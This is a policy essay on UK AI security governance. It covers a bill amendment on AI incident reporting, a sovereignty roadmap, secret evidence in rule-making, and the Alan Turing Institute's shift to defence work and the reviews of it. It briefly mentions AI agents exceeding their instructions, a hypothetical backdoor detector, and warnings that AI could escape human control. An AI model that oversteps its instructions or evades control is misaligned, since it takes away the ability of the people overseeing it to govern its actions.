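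In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Narayan told MPs on 12 October that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services from new threats (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. A related change would limit the sharing of information abroad to the Five Eyes, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

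The amendment took about three months from the incidents, which is fast for a law and was possible only because a suitable bill was already in Parliament. The government must still consult industry and write secondary legislation, the more detailed rules that ministers make under an act. These rules must define an AI incident and set out who reports it and how quickly. A definition that covers only successful attacks on essential services will exclude near misses, but if it covers every occasion when an agent exceeds its instructions, companies could overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

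Smith objected that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion over foreign companies. Broad powers let ministers adapt the rules to a fast-changing field without another bill, but Parliament would have to vote before knowing what the rules will be. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to compare the bill's new protections with the evidence it hears. Its November report also lists the lack of a "power to stop" dangerous AI activity, and a reporting rule would not provide that power.

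The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the DWP attack, ministers promised another amendment, committing them to review whether the rules should cover government services.

### The CETaS roadmap on AI sovereignty

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Alan Turing Institute's security policy centre, mainly turns existing evidence and expert opinion into recommendations for officials. In November 2026 it published a roadmap on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to obtain and control the AI it depends on without another country's permission. Sovereignty matters for security research as well as industry, as the White House's reported block on British testing shows.

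Ministers had already made large spending decisions on the subject. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, with £500 million going to British AI firms and £1.1 billion through a plan for AI hardware. The roadmap cannot have caused those decisions, though it could still influence how officials spend the money or what they request in the 2027 spending review. The best evidence of influence would be ministers adopting a recommendation they had not already planned, which would show much more than agreement between the roadmap and existing policy.

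### An American rule that changed on secret evidence

American cryptography has a clear case of a security finding changing a rule. In 1993 NIST adopted the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA had designed to produce the kind of file fingerprint described above. The NSA then found a weakness, and in 1995 NIST replaced the standard with a version that added one small operation. Federal agencies that needed a secure hash had to use the new version.

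The NSA did not publish the flaw, so outsiders could not tell whether the change made the algorithm stronger or weaker, and for three years they had to trust the agency. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux showed that the NSA had been right by publishing an attack that worked on the original version but not on its replacement.

The NSA's December 2026 call to move to post-quantum cryptography is a weaker example. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* that the government attributed the discoveries to AI companies, and that the NSA issued urgent advice without changing the underlying standards.

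### Pleasing ministers, hiding evidence and justifying old decisions

Researchers who depend on ministers may tell them what they want to hear. AISI is a government body, and CETaS belongs to an institute that ministers have pressed to focus on security. The November letter leaves it unclear whether AISI does this, because its message was alarming but it also supported a G20 plan that Burnham had announced two months earlier.

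Advisers can also have ties to companies. In her September letter, Onwurah questioned how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards applied.

Defenders of close ties can reply that ministers easily ignore a distant institute. Getting a warning to the prime minister on Sunday and to Parliament on Monday is a real advantage. Parliament has had slower access to AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested, although de Zoete was on the list of public witnesses for 13 October. AISI could stay close to ministers and still protect its independence by publishing its main findings on fixed dates, whether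 or not they suited the government's plans.

Secret evidence is harder to deal with. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) criticised unclear US standards for deciding when a model threatens national security. The hash case shows that secret advice can be correct, and publishing a working attack can do harm, but governments can publish the standard they apply without revealing the attack. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) asked for an unclassified explanation of limits on access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. Legislators with access to the annex could then check whether it supported the public explanation.

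Ministers may also use a finding to justify something they have already decided. This can be honest, since later evidence can give them a better reason for a sensible plan, and publishing it lets opponents challenge that reason. It misleads when they imply that the finding prompted the plan. Officials could guard against this by writing down, before a study begins, which decision it should inform and what result would change their minds. For AISI's work on automated research, they might have agreed to lighten the rules if AI's share of the companies' research grew more slowly, and to demand access to models used only inside the companies if it grew faster.

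## Judging a programme and changing its course: the Alan Turing Institute

If officials write down in advance what a study should achieve, other people can check whether it did. This is harder for secret research, because the people who can see the results often work for the agencies that paid for it. The Alan Turing Institute does open research on weather and heart disease as well as work for GCHQ and MI5. Since 2023, an auditor, two review panels, a charity regulator and a member of the House of Lords have each looked into part of the institute, and a minister has pressed it to change direction.

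### Who can judge, and how much they see

A research funder usually has the best view of open work. UKRI can ask for plans and spending records, interview staff and withhold the next payment. It knows less about the work an intelligence agency buys from the same researchers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question GCHQ about classified work, but it oversees everything the agencies do and has little time for a single research project.

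| Judge | What it can examine | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Research funder, such as UKRI | Plans, spending, published work | Secret results that another department paid for |
| Commercial auditor | The organisation's accounts | Whether the research was good or anyone used it |
| National Audit Office | Government spending, including the intelligence agencies' accounts | It can publish little about secret projects |
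| Commons select committees | Public evidence, and private briefings if ministers agree | Most classified documents |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Classified evidence from the agencies | The public may never read its findings, because the prime minister can remove passages |
| Charity Commission | Whether trustees run a charity properly | Scientific quality, and any body that is not a charity |

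If the Turing built a backdoor detector for GCHQ, the institute's auditor could confirm that GCHQ had paid the invoice. A Commons committee could ask the chief executive whether the detector worked, but the chief executive would probably say that the answer was secret. The Intelligence and Security Committee could get the error rate from GCHQ but might not be able to publish it. The United States has a similar gap. GAO could publish an audit of DARPA, but IARPA's budget is secret, so the intelligence committees of Congress do much of the outside scrutiny.

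According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the institute had an income of £49.0 million in the year to March 2025 and spent £58.1 million, covering the gap from its reserves. About £14.4 million of the income, or 29%, came through a trading subsidiary that receives the money from its defence and security partners. The auditor, Crowe, judged the accounts true and fair, so readers can rely on the figures, but its opinion does not cover what the defence partners got for the £14.4 million.

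The subsidiary may exist partly because of charity law. The institute's legal purpose is to further education "for the public benefit", and under English law charitable research should generally reach the public, which secret research cannot do. A trading company that is not a charity has more freedom to do secret research.

### From a small defence centre to a minister's letter

The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as a centre for data science and added AI two years later. In 2019 the institute and its defence and national security partners set up an applied research centre with an initial £3.5 million. According to the University of Southampton's *Alan Turing Institute launches new defence and national security applied research centre*, the new centre was to produce code, demonstrators and other things the security forces could use, and to prove that a technology worked before a company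 took it up. The institute was doing defence work long before ministers demanded more of it.

The institute's wider problems were also old. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that pays the Turing's core grant, commissioned an independent review in 2023. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the review panel found clear value in the institute's work, but thought its governance was holding it back and its financial oversight was too weak to show how it had spent all its public money. Research Live (2024) listed four conditions for future funding: new governance, clarity about what the institute's "Turing 2.0" strategy would do and achieve, a plan for carrying it out, and a five-year financial plan.

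The panel still recommended five more years of funding. It treated a rewritten constitution as the most important condition, and the institute's leaders replied in EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024) that they had already made this change. EPSRC then awarded £100 million for April 2024 to March 2029.

The institute's managers began cutting projects and jobs. In December 2024 scores of staff signed a letter saying they had lost confidence in the leadership. By April 2025 the institute planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects and prioritise defence, the environment and health, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*.

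Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, that July. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that he wanted defence and security at the core of its activities and suggested an overhaul of its leadership. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quoted his statement that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support this focus. Claridge (2025) reported in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that he also made future funding depend on the institute delivering his vision.

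Kyle wanted the institute to depend less on government money from 2026–27, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). This was in tension with his demand for defence research, because the British government is the main customer for British defence research, while companies and charities are more likely to pay for work on health or the climate.

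### Complaints, a resignation and 78 projects

In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing to fulfil its mission. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reports that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint to UKRI had found no concerns.

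Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that the Charity Commission opened a regulatory compliance case. The commission often closes such cases by giving trustees formal advice on their legal duties, and keeps stronger powers, such as suspending a trustee, for statutory inquiries. Formal advice can improve how a board supervises its managers, but it cannot settle whether a national institute should study malware or heart disease. The commission's register entry, *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, listed the charity's reporting as up to date, so meeting filing requirements evidently does not rule out serious unrest.

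Jean Innes, the chief executive, and Gurr replied to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" defence work and build closer ties with the security agencies, but planned to continue environmental and health research that served the government's aims or had private funders, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. The policy continued after Kyle left his post in a reshuffle the same month.

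In October the institute launched a programme covering defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025)). It also asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, how it could best support the government's plans for defence AI. One of its new missions is to protect power grids, water plants and transport from cyber-attack. For this, researchers are building a tool called Smoke and Mirrors, which imitates the control system of an industrial plant. An analyst gives it a suspicious file, and any malware in the file attacks the imitation. The tool then reports what the malware tried to do to the machinery.

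The institute announced at the same time that it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects. Most of the evidence suggests that the cause predated Kyle's letter, although press reports presented this as a result of the letter. The annual report attributes the decisions to the board's strategy and EPSRC's conditions after the 2023 review, and the cuts were under way by April 2025. However, "almost a quarter" of 101 projects is about 25, far fewer than 78. Projects that finished could account for much of the difference, though the letter may have led to some further closures.

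The total of 78 is also a poor measure of what Britain lost, because it combines projects that were closed early with those that were completed or spun out to continue elsewhere. Innes wrote that the decisions were no reflection on quality, so some of the closed projects may have been good science.

### The funder's second review

EPSRC had planned to review the institute partway through the £100 million grant. A member of the House of Lords had already asked, in September 2025, about the institute's progress under the grant, including its performance indicators. Vallance (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, answered for the government that the institute had made progress but needed to go further. He described Kyle's reforms but gave no performance indicators.

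UKRI published the review's findings in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and strong foundations. It also reports that overall strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended:

- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance and a more open way of setting priorities
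- a return to outside scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with the institute's main partners and users, including seats for them on the board
- a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC

The two judgements can both be right. Peer reviewers would rate an excellent method for forecasting sea ice above dull software that saves the electricity grid from an attack, even if no public body needed the forecasting method. A security minister would prefer the software. The word "reinstating" in UKRI's list is more worrying, because it implies that the institute had lost its outside scientific advisers while it was deciding which projects to end.

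EPSRC awarded the grant in 2024 to an institute with broad aims, and Kyle changed those aims a year later. Researchers who kept their original promises could therefore have looked badly aligned by 2026. But the 2023 panel had also complained about unclear purpose, before any minister asked the institute to focus on defence, so the change in aims cannot fully explain the finding on alignment.

UKRI also had a stake in the institute. EPSRC, one of UKRI's research councils, helped found the institute and is one of its six members, which own the charitable company roughly as shareholders own a business. An independent panel reduces this problem, but the funder still decides what the panel should look for and controls the money. When the review appeared, the grant had three years and £63 million left.

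UKRI asked for a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026, which an independent assessor would then review. By early December there was no clear public sign that the institute had delivered the plan or that anyone had assessed it. The institute may have sent it to UKRI privately. If so, publishing at least the success factors would let outsiders in 2029 compare the institute's results with what it had promised.

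The institute has a new chair and a new chief executive, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. The chief executive, George Williamson, came from HMGCC, the government's centre for national security engineering. HMGCC had a new head by 11 May 2026. Williamson described national resilience as the institute's main focus, including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states, in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). He wants Britain to own some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, and thinks the institute could build small models for start-ups, though it cannot match the big laboratories' budgets.

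In July the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a chief scientific officer to convene a scientific advisory board, which would address one of the panel's recommendations. How much scrutiny the board provides will depend on who picks its members and whether it can publish its advice. The chief scientific officer must be eligible for Developed Vetting, so a leading AI scientist who moved to the UK in 2020 would probably fail the ten-year residence test.

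### For and against the turn to defence

Kyle argued that stronger AI was critical to national security, and that the Turing should do research which companies and single universities could not or would not do. In their reply, Innes and Gurr called protecting the country the institute's "duty", though they had a strong financial reason to agree with him. A department spokesperson quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) also argued that it was fair for ministers to have a say because the institute relies heavily on public funding. The accounts show this reliance, with research councils and the defence subsidiary together providing about three-quarters of the institute's income in 2024–25.

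The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued that the institute needed more focus. It said the institute had spread itself too thin across health, the environment and ethics while neglecting defence, and it wanted the whole board replaced, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025). It is plausible that an institute with 101 projects was spread too thin, but not that it neglected defence, since 29% of its income came through its defence subsidiary.

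Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought ministers were using defence work as "cover for broader institutional failure", though he did not object to the work itself. He called a near-exclusive focus on defence a perversion of the institute's original mission, and wanted the Turing to give the government dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. A staff member told the same magazine that a single focus was too narrow because AI is useful in many different areas. In Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025), Harin Sellahewa, a computer scientist at the University of Buckingham, also objected to a narrow focus on defence.

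The lost opportunities could be large. The institute helped Cambridge researchers build Aardvark, which forecasts weather up to ten days ahead on a desktop computer, and the team is working with forecasters in Ghana and Senegal. Few companies would pay for that, so it meets Kyle's test of work that industry would not do. Other researchers made more than 3,800 digital copies of people's hearts to study how age, sex and obesity affect them. Both projects survived the 2025 cuts, but the 2026 panel's single mission leaves less room for them. "Resilience" could be interpreted to include storm forecasts more easily than heart disease. In July 2026 the institute was still advertising environmental posts, though on fixed terms.

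In the Lib Dem Voice article *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, Christian de Vartavan, who runs a blockchain consultancy, proposed a separate organisation for defence AI. He argued that such work needs clearances, special facilities and its own oversight, and that a converted civil institute lacks these. His article also lists several bodies that already do defence AI, including the Turing's own defence centre. Their existence weakens both his case for founding another and Kyle's case, because ministers already had other places to send the work.

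The Turing's independence is harder to measure. Ministers called it independent but made its funding conditional on their plan. Its trustees could legally have refused, but few boards would have, because the core grant was worth over a third of the institute's income. That dependence could discourage unwelcome advice, but Williamson has at least not echoed other official advisers. In October he said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry assign to AI causing human extinction. Seven weeks later AISI warned the prime minister that AI could advance beyond human control. The two views are compatible, but a government can learn from advisers who weigh the same danger differently.

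Some researchers object to military work on principle. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. There is little sign of a similar revolt at the Turing, where the public complaints were mostly about leadership, job cuts and a narrow focus. But researchers who joined to study the heart, for example, did not agree to help choose military targets. The institute could keep more of them by letting them decline weapons projects and by separating those projects from defensive work such as Smoke and Mirrors, which many of them might accept.

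The case for giving the institute a clearer focus is stronger than the case for making that focus defence. Two panels, about three years apart, found that the institute lacked a clear enough purpose, but neither finding shows that it contributes most in defence. To establish that, ministers would need to compare what an extra £1 million achieves at the Turing with what it achieves at Dstl or a university.

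### Questions for judging any programme

A programme can estimate what its funding achieved by comparing the applicants it only just funded with those it nearly funded. Suppose it ranks 60 proposals and funds the best 20. Two years later, seven of the ten teams just above the line have a working tool, and so do four of the ten just below it. The funding probably produced about three extra tools from those ten grants. Ten teams on each side are too few for a firm answer, but this comparison is still better than crediting the programme with everything its grantees did.

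LASR's ten doctoral students at Oxford are the part of the programme most likely to be new. Its work at Belfast and the Turing is less clearly new, because Belfast already had the Cyber-AI Hub and the Turing had a defence centre five years before LASR began.

**Who uses the results?** A programme should be able to name a unit and show that it still uses the tool a year or two later. By this test the Turing's environmental work has a better public record than its defence work, because the Met Office and African forecasters can talk about what they are doing. An NCSC research lead endorsed the infrastructure mission in the annual report, but he described what it "promises" rather than any current use. LASR has named no government user of its research and no buyer of its start-ups' products.

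**What was stopped?** Some projects should fail in a programme that funds risky research, and its managers should notice when they do. Germany's Cyberagentur reported 26 dropped projects. The Turing's figure of 78 closed or completed projects would be more useful if it separated the two groups and gave the reasons. LASR has announced no closures, but this may be only because it is young and its company programmes end automatically after eight or ten weeks.

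Outsiders can check the £15.2 million of public money announced for LASR and the names of its main partners, but not how the partners divided the money. The Turing's annual report describes the institute as a founding member of LASR but gives its defence subsidiary's income as one sum, so it does not show the institute's share.

If most of LASR's work is classified, as Doughty predicted, the government could ask two security-cleared scientists from outside the partnership to examine it each year. They could publish a page on whether the work met its aims and whether anyone was using it, without describing the methods. At £1,000 a day for ten days each, each review would cost £20,000, just over 0.1% of what ministers have promised the laboratory.
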